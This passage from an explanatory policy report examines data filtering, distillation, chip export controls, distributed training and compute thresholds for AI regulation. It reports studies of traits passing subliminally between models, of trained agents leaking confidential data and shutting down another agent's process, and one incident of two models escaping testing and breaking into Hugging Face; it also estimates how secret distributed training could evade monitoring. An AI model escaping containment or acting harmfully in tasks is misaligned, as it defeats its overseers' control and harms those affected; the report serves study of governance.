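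1 − 0.98^11 = 0.20

In practice the errors would not be independent, because a document that fooled the filter once is likely to fool it again.

A filter for trillions of tokens must also be very strict. O'Brien and colleagues tested their models' resistance with 300 million tokens, about one for every 21,000 rewritten web tokens made for Trinity. If text on the filtered subject still made up that share of the Trinity tokens after filtering, there would be as much of it as in the test. Its effect might differ, because it would be spread throughout training instead of concentrated at the end.

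Information filtered out of pretraining data can also reach a model through post-training. DeepSeek trained its small distilled models on reasoning that R1 wrote, and reasoning about a chemistry problem can contain chemical facts. A filter applied only to pretraining data does not cover this text.

Some newer forms of distillation leave even less to examine. Reflection trained separate expert models and merged them into Beam with on-policy distillation. In this method, the student writes the text and the teacher supplies its probabilities for each possible next token. Training then moves the student's probabilities closer to the teacher's. The teacher writes no document that a classifier could score, so a developer would have to filter the probabilities or choose a teacher that lacks the unwanted knowledge.

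These routes follow from how the training methods work, but none of the experiments described here measured how much filtered knowledge returns through them. A direct test would pretrain a student model on filtered text, train it on screened output from an unfiltered teacher, and then check whether it has learned what the filter removed.

O'Brien and colleagues came close to such a test by accident. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite papers on the removed subject with false facts, then trained their models on the result. This often raised the filtered models' scores, though the researchers had expected it to make the models' ignorance more durable. They suspect that the text taught the models no true facts but made them familiar enough with the subject to exploit shortcuts in the test. The result is a reason for caution about adding generated text on a filtered subject, but it isn't evidence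 that the models regained the removed knowledge.

There is better evidence for the reverse case, in which the teacher lacks the knowledge. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained a language model with 100 million parameters on English and Korean, then suppressed its Korean with unlearning, a form of post-training meant to remove an ability. Further training on Korean quickly brought the ability back. But when they trained a student from random weights to imitate the suppressed model, the student learned English and, when later trained on Korean, learned it much more slowly than the suppressed model had, in some cases almost as slowly as a model that had never seen Korean. They found similar patterns with arithmetic and, on a more realistic scale, with the WMDP test.

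A student can therefore fail to acquire an ability that its teacher does not show, even if the ability is still hidden in the teacher's weights. An unfiltered teacher that does show the ability would probably pass it on, since the purpose of distillation is to transfer abilities. It is still unknown how much of the ability the student would acquire if the teacher's text were carefully screened.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

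A filter might also fail because a teacher's output carries information that no reader would notice. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment. The researchers told a teacher model to love cats, then had it continue lists of random numbers. They discarded any output containing more than numbers and separators, and trained a student on the rest. After this training, the student was more likely to say cats when asked for its favourite animal.

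Cloud and colleagues found this when teacher and student came from the same starting model, and not when the two started from independent random weights. They also gave a mathematical reason, which works as follows in simplified form. Teacher and student begin with the same weights, and training then changes the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ. Let J be the matrix that describes how a model's outputs respond to small changes in its weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. If the student takes a small step to reduce the squared difference, its weights move in the direction JᵀJΔ, and:

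Δ · (JᵀJΔ) = |JΔ|² ≥ 0

The student's step therefore never points away from the change that gave the teacher its trait, even if the training data is unrelated to the trait. The argument fails if the two models start from different weights.

This condition would let developers take the easy precaution of using a teacher from a different model family. Two studies from 2026 reach different conclusions about how reliable the effect and its limits are. Nief and colleagues consider the effect a fragile product of LoRA, a fine-tuning method that saves computation by training a small addition to the weights and leaving the rest unchanged. The effect disappeared in their tests when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. With the same system prompt in training and testing, one student mentioned wolves in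 up to 50.4 per cent of its answers, compared with 8.9 per cent before training. Without that prompt in the test, the figure was 12.9 per cent.

*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) found the effect even when all the weights were trained, and between models that differed in starting weights, training data, size and architecture. Sharing a starting model still made a large difference when students learned from number lists. In the Pythia family of small models, 97 per cent of students with a teacher from the same model developed a stronger preference than any student in the comparison group, and their median increase was 35.3 percentage points. When starting weights and the order of training data both differed, 19 per cent of students did so, with a median increase of 0.8 points.

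With on-policy distillation, the difference between related and unrelated models was much less clear. A preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, even though the researchers had screened the student's training text so that it did not mention bears. In a related test, leaving animal names out of the probabilities the student learned from greatly reduced the transfer, though some remained when teacher and student came from the same model.

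All these results concern preferences for animals and, in some tests, trees or colours, and most come from very small models. Learning a laboratory method means learning many exact details, not just shifting a few probabilities as a preference requires. Neither study showed facts passing through unrelated data, so subliminal learning is not yet evidence that dangerous knowledge can get past a filter this way.

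This is a bigger problem for filters meant to change how a model behaves. O'Brien and colleagues had already suggested that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as toxicity. They cite two studies in which models trained on data filtered to remove harmful content were sometimes easier to manipulate than models trained on unfiltered data.

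### Whether generated data is easier to screen

Synthetic data also gives developers control that they lack over web data. A developer can choose which prompts a teacher model receives, leave out a dangerous subject before any text exists, and record which model wrote each document. *It's All Training* reports that its synthetic corpus ranked among the best open training sets on outside safety scores, alongside text derived from Wikipedia.

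Generated text may also be easier for a classifier to judge. Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best classifier on documents it had written itself. But when they added it as a second check on real pretraining documents, the model's score on harmful questions rose slightly instead of falling. They suspect that the real documents differed too much from the generated ones. A developer that mixes web pages with synthetic text would therefore need to test its classifier on both.

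In *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough*, Dixit (2026) tested filtering on synthetic records of AI agents at work. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote about 1,000 records in which an agent used software tools and sometimes did something harmful, such as shutting down another agent's process. Dixit trained Meta's Llama 3.3 70B on several versions of these records and measured how often the model leaked confidential information in a fictional scenario.

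| Training records | Leaking rate |
|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 4.6% |
| With harmful actions | 24.9% |
| The same records with harmful actions removed | 24.6% |
| Harmless from the start, written by Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.5% |
| Harmless from the start, written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.0% |

Removing the harmful actions made almost no difference, but asking for harmless records in the first place did, and so did the choice of teacher. This suggests that developers can make synthetic data safer through their prompts and teachers, but can't rely on cleaning it afterwards. The experiment used one student model and a single prompt for the leaking scenario. It also measured behaviour, which leaves open whether a filter would remove dangerous facts from the same kind of data.

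In a similar comparison of image models, *No Safe Dose* (2026) reports that models trained on synthetic images still produced some unsafe pictures after the researchers removed every training image that any of their automated judges flagged as suspicious. Models trained on real images did worse, with an unsafe rate of 23.1 per cent. Later fine-tuning on only safe images increased the rate in every case.

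Some safety methods rewrite harmful text instead of deleting it. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) describes earlier work that synthetically rewrote pretraining text to make it safer while keeping as much information as possible, and found that the resulting models stayed much safer after harmless fine-tuning. Keeping the information is sensible when the aim is better behaviour, but not when the aim is to prevent the model from learning that information.

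The argument that screening becomes easier also depends on the developer controlling how the text is made. About 70 per cent of Motif 3's corpus came from a collection released by NVIDIA, so Motif's developers did not choose the prompts or teachers for any synthetic text it contained. The web now includes text written by unknown models. And when a developer has a model rewrite web pages, most of the subjects still come from the web.

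*DETER* (2026) investigates an approach that relies less on where the text came from. During pretraining, periodic updates to the weights suppress a chosen subject, with the aim of making it harder to learn later. Another option is to remove the knowledge from the teacher. Lee and colleagues developed a version of their method that damages an unlearned model's weights and then repairs them by distillation. At its strongest setting, it matched the durability of perfect filtering on their language and arithmetic tasks, using 60 to 80 per cent of the compute needed to retrain from scratch. It needed labels for only 0.01 per cent of the pretraining data.

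A company that distils its own large model into smaller ones could add this step fairly easily. A developer that buys answers from another company's model has no access to that model's weights, so it would instead have to screen the answers or persuade the other company to offer a model without the knowledge.

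## Controls that assume training needs one large cluster of chips

Governments can also monitor and restrict the chips used to train a model. Weights and training data can cross a border over the internet, but tens of thousands of chips need a building, a power supply and a seller who knows the buyer. Until recently, the chips in a large training run also had to sit close together, with fast links between them. Watching large data centres for signs of frontier training relied on this, as did the American export rule of October 2022, which restricted chips partly by the speed of their links.

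### Why the chips had to sit together

A frontier model is too big for one chip, and no single chip could process the training data in a lifetime, so developers split both the model and the data across many chips. In the simplest arrangement, data parallelism, each group of chips holds its own copy of the model and processes a different part of the current batch of text. Each group calculates how the weights should change, and the groups then average these changes so that every copy stays identical before they go on to the next batch. The chips exchange updates several times a second, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*.

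Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) works out how long this would take over an ordinary internet connection. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters. Sending a 32-bit number for each of them, and receiving the averages back, at 60 megabits per second takes:

2 × (671 × 10^9) × 32 / (60 × 10^6) ≈ 716,000 seconds, or about 8 days

Training needed about 235,000 such exchanges, which would take more than 5,000 years. Links inside a data centre are thousands of times faster, but even there, adding chips means moving more data every second. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* estimates that, with present technology, this data movement would make a three-month training run inefficient beyond about 2 × 10^28 FLOP.

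*Agora* (2026) lists three assumptions of the usual training method: fast links in a fixed layout, identical chips, and a stable stock of hardware under one owner. These conditions made frontier training hard to hide, which helped governments.

### Watching large data centres

Power use is the most obvious sign of a large training cluster. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that training BLOOM, an open language model from 2022, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of 150 kilowatts. According to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, xAI's Colossus data centre in Memphis draws 350 megawatts, more than 2,000 times as much. Satellites can also detect the heat from such a cluster.

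These signals show that a site is large but not what it is used for. Climate simulations also use a lot of power, and Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring would mistake other work for AI training. Cloud companies can identify training more reliably because they see network traffic and how hard each chip is working. Classifiers using such data have recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy in cooperative settings, but accuracy falls when a customer spreads training over several providers.

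Biden's 2023 executive order covered computing clusters as well as models. It applied to clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations per second with links faster than 100 gigabits per second. Reaching that computing speed would take roughly 100,000 of Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of the time, and such a cluster could in theory perform 10^26 operations in 12 days. In 2024, Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* warned that such size limits would miss a training run divided among several facilities.

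Splitting a training run across sites doesn't reduce its official compute total. A model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations is over California's threshold whether the developer used one site or ten. But regulators in America, Europe and Britain rely on developers to report their own figures, and Ansari found that none of them has an independent technical way to check. So watching data centres matters for catching a developer who reports nothing.

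### The export limit on links between chips

The US Commerce Department's rule of October 2022 required a licence to sell China any chip that exceeded limits on both its processing speed and how fast it could exchange data with other chips. The second limit, 600 gigabytes per second, followed directly from how developers trained models. A chip with slower links could still do useful work in a small group but would perform worse in a cluster of thousands.

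Within weeks, Nvidia had the A800 ready. It was an A100 with the same processing speed, but with its links to other chips slowed from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second. Nvidia made the H800 the same way, slowing the H100's links from 900 to 400. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, using software that kept the chips calculating while data moved between them. The slower links made large training runs harder for Chinese developers but did not prevent them.

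In October 2023 the department dropped the link limit and began sorting chips by total processing performance, which is the number of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers involved. It also limited performance density, which is total processing performance divided by the chip's area, to stop manufacturers from selling several small chips in place of a big one. The new rule covered the A800 and the H800.

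Nvidia then designed the H20, which had about 15 per cent of the H100's processing speed but more memory, faster access to that memory, and links at the full 900 gigabytes per second, because the rule no longer limited link speed. The H20 is poor for pretraining but good for running a finished model, because the speed at which a chip generates tokens depends mostly on how fast it can read the weights from memory. Epoch AI notes that memory is also the bottleneck when a model generates its attempts during reinforcement learning, and that this can take more chip time than adjusting the weights afterwards. The 2023 rule measured what mattered for pretraining just before developers began to move much of their computation away from it.

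In April 2025 the US government required a licence for the H20 and for any chip that matched its memory or link speed, which made link speed a criterion again. That summer it allowed H20 sales in exchange for a share of the revenue. In January 2026 it began reviewing exports of the much stronger H200 to China case by case instead of presuming refusal. It did so because it had decided to allow sales of better chips, not because the metric had failed. In July Amodei was still asking for tighter controls.

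Whatever metric they use, the controls also need someone to find out where chips go after the sale. Ansari points out that the export rules themselves give officials no way to detect resale through third countries or to stop a restricted buyer from renting the same chips through a cloud service.

### Training with infrequent communication

In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind published DiLoCo, a method that lets groups of chips work separately for much longer. Every site starts from the same weights, θ, and trains on its own share of the data for a number of steps, H, without contacting the others. If site m ends with the weights θ_m, its contribution is the difference between the two, and the system averages the contributions of all M sites:

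Δ = (1/M) × Σ (θ − θ_m)

It then uses Δ to update the shared weights, carrying over some momentum from earlier rounds, and the sites start the next round from the updated weights. With H at 500, the sites communicate 500 times less often. Later versions also round the numbers the sites send, leave out the smallest changes, and exchange one part of the model while training continues.

The drawback is that the copies diverge between exchanges, and averaging several good models doesn't necessarily produce a good one. According to Epoch AI, going from one site to eight has the same effect as dividing the training compute by 1.5. If every further eightfold increase had the same effect, a run across 10,000 sites (about 4.4 eightfold increases) would need 1.5^4.4, or about six times, as much compute as a centralised one.

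Google has its own reasons for wanting to train models without one large cluster. In a conventional run, one broken chip can stop all the others. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation of 1.2 million chips, each failing about once a year. The conventional method did useful work 58 per cent of the time, while the new method, which divided the chips into eight independent groups, did so 88 per cent of the time. Models with 5 billion parameters trained under these conditions scored 69.7 and 69.8 on average across a set of text tests. The new method used about a hundredth of the bandwidth. In a real run, Google DeepMind (2026) trained a model with 12 billion parameters across four American regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. These models are small, and the method may not work as well at a trillion parameters.

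Reinforcement learning is easier to spread out than pretraining, because most of the work is generating attempts, which a chip can do without communicating with the others. The start-up Prime Intellect trained its 32-billion-parameter model INTELLECT-2 this way on more than 800 machines, which generated attempts using slightly outdated versions of the model. The industry's shift towards reinforcement learning therefore weakens the assumption that training needs a single site, even if DiLoCo improves no further.

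*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes two uses of these methods: large companies joining several of their own data centres, and communities pooling chips over the internet. The first hardly affects monitoring, because each site is still enormous. A well-funded developer who wants to stay hidden is a harder case for a regulator.

### MIRI's proposed limits

That case matters most for an outright ban. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted one for MIRI's Technical Governance Team. The United States and China would lead a coalition that holds AI development below a fixed scale, possibly for decades, until researchers know how to make much stronger systems safe. It has three limits on training:

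| Training compute | Rule |
|---|---|
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Allowed if the coalition approves the run in advance and monitors it |
| Post-training of an existing model above 10^23 FLOP | Prohibited |

The strict limit is deliberately below the frontier. It would have made training DeepSeek-V3 illegal, at about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. People have already downloaded the weights of many models over the strict limit, and no treaty can get them back. The post-training limit is meant to stop anyone from improving those models much.

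A regulator enforcing California's law can tolerate some dishonest reporting, but under the draft each power would suspect the other of running a secret project, so inspectors would have to be able to find the chips. The draft would move every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, into declared facilities, where inspectors would check whether the chips were training a new model or running an old one. Smaller clusters could stay where they were, as long as nobody networked them together.

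The figure of 16 comes from the limits on training. At 8-bit precision, an H100 can perform about 1.98 × 10^15 operations per second, and a well-run cluster achieves perhaps half of that:

16 × 1.98 × 10^15 × 0.5 ≈ 1.6 × 10^16 operations per second

At that rate a cluster would reach 10^22 operations in about a week and 10^24 in two years. An unmonitored group could easily pass the lower limit, but reaching the upper one would be slow.

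Clusters that small would probably be hard to find. Scher and colleagues think sites with 100,000 H100s are easy to find and sites with 10,000 probably are too. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and they expect detection to become quite difficult below 100. In a post explaining the limits, MIRI concedes that a cluster of 16 "probably isn't reliably monitorable".

Algorithmic progress would make compute limits harder to maintain every year. Barnett writes that such a regime works only if advanced models need large, monitored clusters and models trained below the limit stay harmless. Better training methods make both conditions less likely to hold. At the low estimate of a threefold gain each year, giving the same protection would mean lowering the 16-chip threshold to one chip after about two and a half years, and the training ban's threshold from 10^24 to 10^22 FLOP in a little over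 four. The draft would therefore restrict research, as Barnett also favours, and allow monitored training runs to use only approved methods. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that restricting research is normally a bad idea.

### Rahman's estimates

Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, asks whether a well-funded developer could exceed various compute thresholds using only groups of chips too small to require registration under MIRI's proposal. He works at MIRI, so he is testing his own institute's proposal. He assumes consumer-grade internet connections and a training run of up to two years.

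That is far longer than companies train today, for a reason that Rahman takes from earlier work by Epoch AI. A long run is worthwhile only if a later, shorter one with better chips, methods and funding wouldn't overtake it. If those three improve at yearly rates g_H, g_S and g_I, the longest sensible run in years is:

T = 1 / (g_H + g_S + g_I)

At recent rates, T is about four and a half months, but under a treaty that had slowed all three, it would be about two years. A successful agreement would therefore make slow, hidden training more worthwhile than it is now, but would also give investigators longer to find it.

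Rahman's model starts with the operations the chips actually perform, C, and reduces that number twice:

C_local = C × η

C_quality = C_local × χ

The first factor, η, covers the efficiency lost because the sites communicate rarely, compress what they send and let their copies of the model drift apart. C_local is thus the compute that a single data centre would need for the same run. The second factor, χ, covers the efficiency lost by training a small model on more data than is optimal, which the developer has to do because the memory at small sites limits the size of the model.

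For a C_local of 10^25, η is 0.37, so the chips have to perform about 2.7 × 10^25 operations. With χ at about 0.63, the finished model is as good as an ideally proportioned one trained in a single data centre with 6.4 × 10^24. Rahman estimates these minimum hardware costs:

| C_local | Where that threshold applies | Hardware cost | C_quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | MIRI's proposed ban | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10^24 |
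| 10^25 | EU AI Act | $31 million | 6.4 × 10^24 |
| 10^26 | California's SB 53 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10^25 |

The bottom row is much less alarming than Rahman's conclusion suggests. No developer would spend $3.8 billion to escape a law that mainly requires it to publish reports and fines it up to $1 million for a violation, especially when the resulting model would be only about as good as one trained normally with a fifth of the compute. Avoiding the European threshold costs much less, but the developer couldn't openly sell the model in Europe without attracting questions. Secrecy is worth the expense only where the training itself is forbidden, and in that case it costs $1.6 million.

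That lowest figure is also the most reliable. The largest published run of this type, Covenant-72B, used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about half of MIRI's strict limit and nearly five times its limit for post-training. The 10^26 estimate is for more than 200 times as much compute. Rahman fitted his efficiency factors to experiments with at most 16 copies of the model and extrapolates them to as many as 250 times that number. He says the values are very uncertain beyond 10^26. He also assumes that the developer has tens of trillions of tokens of good data for the largest runs. However, χ probably penalizes the middle row too heavily, because companies now choose to train models on seven times the ideal amount of data, as that row assumes.

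Rahman rejects two countermeasures. Capping internet speeds would burden everyone, and he doubts that monitoring traffic would identify training at all. He recommends these instead:

- **A chip registry**, ideally with chips that can prove where they are. Distributed training wastes compute, so it needs more chips than a normal run and is harder to supply from untracked stock.
- **Rewards and protection for whistleblowers.** Hundreds of sites need many more staff than one does, and any of them might talk. The US Senate has passed a bill that would pay people for reporting chip smuggling, and Rahman would extend the idea to illegal training.
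- **Inspections at short notice**, like the 18 a year that the United States and Russia carried out on each other's nuclear sites. Evidence from one site could expose the rest.
- **A limit on memory** as well as processing speed for unregistered clusters, set at the 1,280 gigabytes of 16 H100s.

Rahman thinks the memory limit would raise the cost of a 10^25 FLOP model by about half and require roughly five times as many sites for the same quality. He presents the limit as an amendment to MIRI's draft, but the draft's definition of a cluster already includes it. His $31 million cost estimate assumes groups of chips that exceed the limit, so under the draft's wording the figure should be nearer $46 million.

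Rahman expects the registry and the whistleblower programme to work less well against governments than against companies. A programme run by one country, for example, can't easily reach insiders in another state's secret project. He rates inspections and the memory limit as moderately effective against both. Chips that report their location would make the registry much stronger, but current chips lack the feature. Ansari cites an estimate that governance mechanisms on chips would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years before enough of them were in use.

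### Why frontier runs still use large sites

Companies with nothing to hide have little reason to train over the public internet, because it wastes compute and they can afford data centres. At the end of 2025, Epoch AI found that the largest pretraining runs over the internet had used about a thousandth of the compute of the largest centralised ones. The biggest active network was about 300 times slower than a frontier data centre.

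The compute used for training over the internet was growing about 20-fold a year, compared with 5-fold for frontier training, and would catch up in about five and a half years if both rates held. Epoch AI doubts that they will, because someone would have to supply the chips. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, had enough computing power at its peak for a run of about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, which matches the frontier of 2023. A network with about $30 billion of equipment, as much as Bitcoin's, could reach 3 × 10^27 FLOP. Epoch AI expects internet training to stay behind the frontier for the rest of this decade.

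The big companies might split their training runs across several sites anyway, since few places can supply 10 gigawatts of electricity. Epoch AI has outlined such a run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, but expects developers to build single sites of several gigawatts first. Each of the dozen sites would be easy to see from space. Barnett agrees that most of the world's AI computing power is still in relatively few large data centres.

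Watching those data centres is therefore still a good way to find out who is training the most advanced models, and distributed training has done little to weaken it so far. It was never a good way to find every model trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, and the gap between those two tasks grows as algorithms improve. Epoch AI similarly concludes that rules relying on large data centres can't be enforced below the scale of training that internet projects can reach.

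### Changing a rule and changing a treaty

The Commerce Department took a year to replace its limit on links between chips. It didn't need a vote in Congress or the consent of a foreign government, and it could change which quantity it limited as well as the threshold. The new rule came too late for chips that China had already bought, and another gap soon opened, though officials could respond to that too. They could also loosen the rule just as quickly, as they did in January 2026.

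Arms-control treaties usually set fixed numerical limits. Scher and colleagues cite the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. That limit could stay the same for decades because a 150-kiloton explosion does the same damage whenever it happens. A fixed limit on training compute would weaken over time, because the model that can be trained with 10^24 FLOP gets stronger each year.

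The MIRI draft allows for this. The head of its technical body could lower the training limits or the permitted cluster size at once if waiting would be dangerous. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the executive council approved it, and the United States and China would each have a veto. This is faster on paper than any agency, but it would require two rivals to agree repeatedly to search for smaller clusters on their own territory, at growing cost to their own companies. The veto would also stop either country from raising the limits alone, as an agency can. But if the two failed to agree, the limit would stay at 10^24 while the models people could train under it kept getting stronger.

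## What has been proposed in place of a compute threshold

Legislators need months or years to amend a compute threshold, and better training methods then make the new threshold less effective too. Several proposals would change how the law decides who has duties. A law could cover large companies whatever they train, or any model that does well on a test of dangerous abilities. It could also require officials to reconsider the threshold every year, or take account of the compute a model uses after training.

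A hypothetical case helps to compare these proposals. A company with a few dozen employees uses 10^24 FLOP to distil a model that gives expert help with hacking, then publishes the weights. This much compute is a hundredth of the American thresholds and a tenth of the European threshold for systemic risk. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, the chips cost about $700,000.

### Regulating the developer

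Ball and Ramakrishnan offer sample wording for a statute that would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on developing broadly capable AI models in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. The amount is only an illustration. They reason that the five to ten American companies at the frontier change much more slowly than their models, and that legislators can follow a company's spending more easily than its training methods.

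Under Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach, a company would report at regular intervals on any major new abilities in whatever it trains, stores or runs, and between reports if it made a decision likely to bring a large gain in abilities. Nobody would have to decide whether synthetic data counts as training, or what makes a model new, which is hard to settle when a developer keeps fine-tuning and recombining its models and may never release one that is clearly new. The rules could also cover risks that don't belong to any one model, such as poor protection of a valuable algorithm, or dozens of small models working together.

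A spending test would cover all the Claude models that Anthropic trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, if the company spent enough. California's revenue test doesn't have this effect, because it applies only to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model above the compute threshold.

Members of Congress have not settled on one trigger. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, from August 2026, describes a bipartisan House draft that copies California's definition. Two bills introduced that summer use money as the trigger instead, according to thezvi's *AI #179 Part 2*.

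| Federal proposal | Trigger | What it brings |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act (draft) | More than 10^26 training operations, as in California | A federal definition of a frontier model |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Very large revenue and AI spending | The full licensing scheme |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Revenue already earned | A duty to be able to shut a model down |

Thezvi points out that the AI Kill Switch Act covers models based on their past revenue, so every new model starts outside the law, although its first day may be the most dangerous. Ball and Ramakrishnan's wording avoids this gap by including planned spending. A laboratory that raised $3 billion in January and planned to spend half of it by December would have duties at once, even if it had never sold anything.

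A company might also split itself into several smaller ones, each below the limit. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that courts and regulators already know how to treat related companies as one, for example through the common-control tests in banking law. With so few companies at the frontier, an attempt to split up this way would be obvious.

Ball and Ramakrishnan have less to say about small developers. The company in the hypothetical spends less than $1 million, and a limit low enough to include it would also include a great many start-ups. They accept that their approach may be inadequate once models well behind the frontier become dangerous, and write that they have no very good answer. They suggest that a second set of rules might cover such companies if there were only a few. Otherwise, they would spend heavily on making critical infrastructure harder to attack, because strict controls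 on who may possess a model would threaten personal liberty and might not work without other countries' cooperation.

Rules for large developers could still reach the hypothetical company indirectly. If it bought its training answers from a leading laboratory, a regulator could require that laboratory to look for customers collecting answers in bulk. This wouldn't help if the answers came from an open-weight model running on the company's own chips.

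### Triggering duties by measured capability

President Trump's Executive Order 14409, from June 2026, uses a test of hacking ability. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), the Treasury, the Department of War and the Department of Homeland Security were to develop a classified benchmark and decide what level of ability makes a model a "covered frontier model". Wilson Sonsini, another law firm, adds that the departments had 60 days to do this and that developers take part voluntarily. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a Congressional Research Service publication, says the order has two aims, to speed up innovation and to improve security.

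Under the framework that followed in August, a participating company gives government evaluators access to its model for up to 30 days before release, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026). That is long enough for hacking tests with large token budgets, which can take days.

A capability trigger depends on what a model can do, not on how a developer built it. A model trained with 6 × 10^25 FLOP would qualify if it could hack well enough, whether it gained that skill from better algorithms, reinforcement learning or a teacher model. The trigger works only if officials have chosen the right abilities to test, the tests bring out those abilities, and testers get the model before it can do harm.

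The last assumption is the weakest, because an ability can't be measured until a model has it, whereas compute is known before training starts. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that dangerous traits are likely to arise during training, when they are hardest to measure. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) recounts how two models escaped and broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, while OpenAI was still testing them internally. A review in the 30 days before release could easily come after such an incident.

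Ball and Ramakrishnan also warn that if finding a dangerous ability brings legal duties, developers have a reason not to look for one. Government testing removes much of that incentive, but only for developers that submit their models.

A developer can recalculate its own training compute and dispute an official figure, but it can't check whether a classified benchmark was fair or scored correctly. Officials have good reasons for secrecy, since developers could train on published tasks and attackers could learn from them. Yet the result can decide whether a product goes on sale. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, from ARI, an advocacy group that wants federal AI rules, charges that the administration regularly stops frontier releases on "unspecified criteria". Thezvi described the draft framework as voluntary in name only. If they are right, companies face a requirement without the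 usual published standard and route of appeal.

In Europe, the Commission can designate highly capable models that fall below the compute threshold, and it could in principle use this power on the hypothetical company's model. But a small distilled model might be excellent at hacking and mediocre at everything else, which would make it hard to call equivalent to the most advanced models. The Commission would also have to learn about the model first, and by then people would have downloaded the weights.

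The American order would miss the company for a simpler reason: participation is voluntary. If the company's model had helped with biological weapons instead of hacking, the benchmark wouldn't have tested for that danger.

A compulsory test before every release would catch the model, but it would impose the burden that compute thresholds were meant to avoid. One compromise is to keep a low compute threshold, perhaps 10^23 FLOP, and require a cheap automated test for models above it, with a full evaluation only for those that do well. University laboratories would then have to do some testing. The rule would also not bind a company that released its model from a country without such a rule.

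Others would combine several measures. In June 2025, California's expert working group recommended considering benchmark results, the number of commercial users and the level of risk, as well as compute, when setting thresholds, according to Mondaq's *California AI Policy Report Outlines Proposed Comprehensive Regulatory Framework*. The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to have CAISI, the federal testing centre, write a definition based on dangerous capabilities and update it regularly. CAISI would develop it with the companies, which at least makes a wholly secret standard less likely.

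### Revising the definition on a schedule

SB 53 keeps the compute threshold but requires a yearly review. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend to the legislature whether to change the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". According to California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, it must take five things into account:

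- similar thresholds in federal law and international standards
- the views of academics, industry, open-source developers and government bodies
- whether developers can tell before training or release that the law will apply to them
- how simple the definition is to apply
- whether outsiders can verify who meets it

The third and fifth of these favour compute and revenue over capability tests. A developer can forecast its training compute, but can't know before training how its model will score, and outsiders can't verify a score on a classified benchmark. The Department could still recommend a capability trigger, but it would have to explain why the benefits outweighed these drawbacks.

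The Department can only advise. According to the California State Assembly analysis, an earlier version of the bill let the Attorney General change by regulation which developers it covered, but lawmakers replaced that power with the yearly report. The European Commission has more authority because Article 51(3) of the AI Act allows it to amend the threshold, and lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons to do so.

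Even so, the Commission had not committed to a change by April 2026. A review clause guarantees only a review, and any update still depends on officials noticing a change in practice, agreeing on its direction and acting on it.

The legislative process is also slow. Suppose the Department recommends a threshold of 10^25 FLOP in January 2027 and the legislature adopts it that year. An ordinary law would take effect in January 2028, according to Wiblin in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*. By then, an ability that took 10^25 FLOP in January 2027 would take a third as much compute at the slowest estimated rate of algorithmic progress, and a sixtieth as much at the fastest.

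The Department accepted comments for the first review until 1 June 2026. Six months later, Sam McCandlish of Anthropic disclosed how little compute most of the year's Claude models had taken. The Department can still consider his figures, because the law requires it to assess recent developments, but commenters could not have discussed them.

Legislators could write the reductions into the law so that they don't depend on political will each year, but they would have to choose the rate in advance. Starting from 10^26 FLOP, a threshold that fell by a factor of 3 each year would be 3.7 × 10^24 after three years, which might still be too high. If it fell by a factor of 60 each year, it would be 4.6 × 10^20, which would cover student projects.

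The Department's review could also settle who is responsible for a model built on another company's model. SB 53 counts the compute used for the original training run together with the compute used for later changes. Lawfare, a publication on law and security, gives the example of Airbnb, which makes extensive use of Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen. If the law adds Alibaba's compute to Airbnb's own, fine-tuning Qwen for customer service might technically make Airbnb a frontier developer. If it doesn't, companies could offer near-frontier models with little oversight by fine-tuning open weights. Lawfare suggests counting the combined compute but narrowing the kinds of company that qualify as frontier developers.

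If the hypothetical company starts from someone else's large open-weight model, adding the original developer's compute might take the total past 10^26 FLOP. The company would then have to publish a transparency report regardless of its revenue. If it trains a small model from random weights, it has no earlier compute to add.

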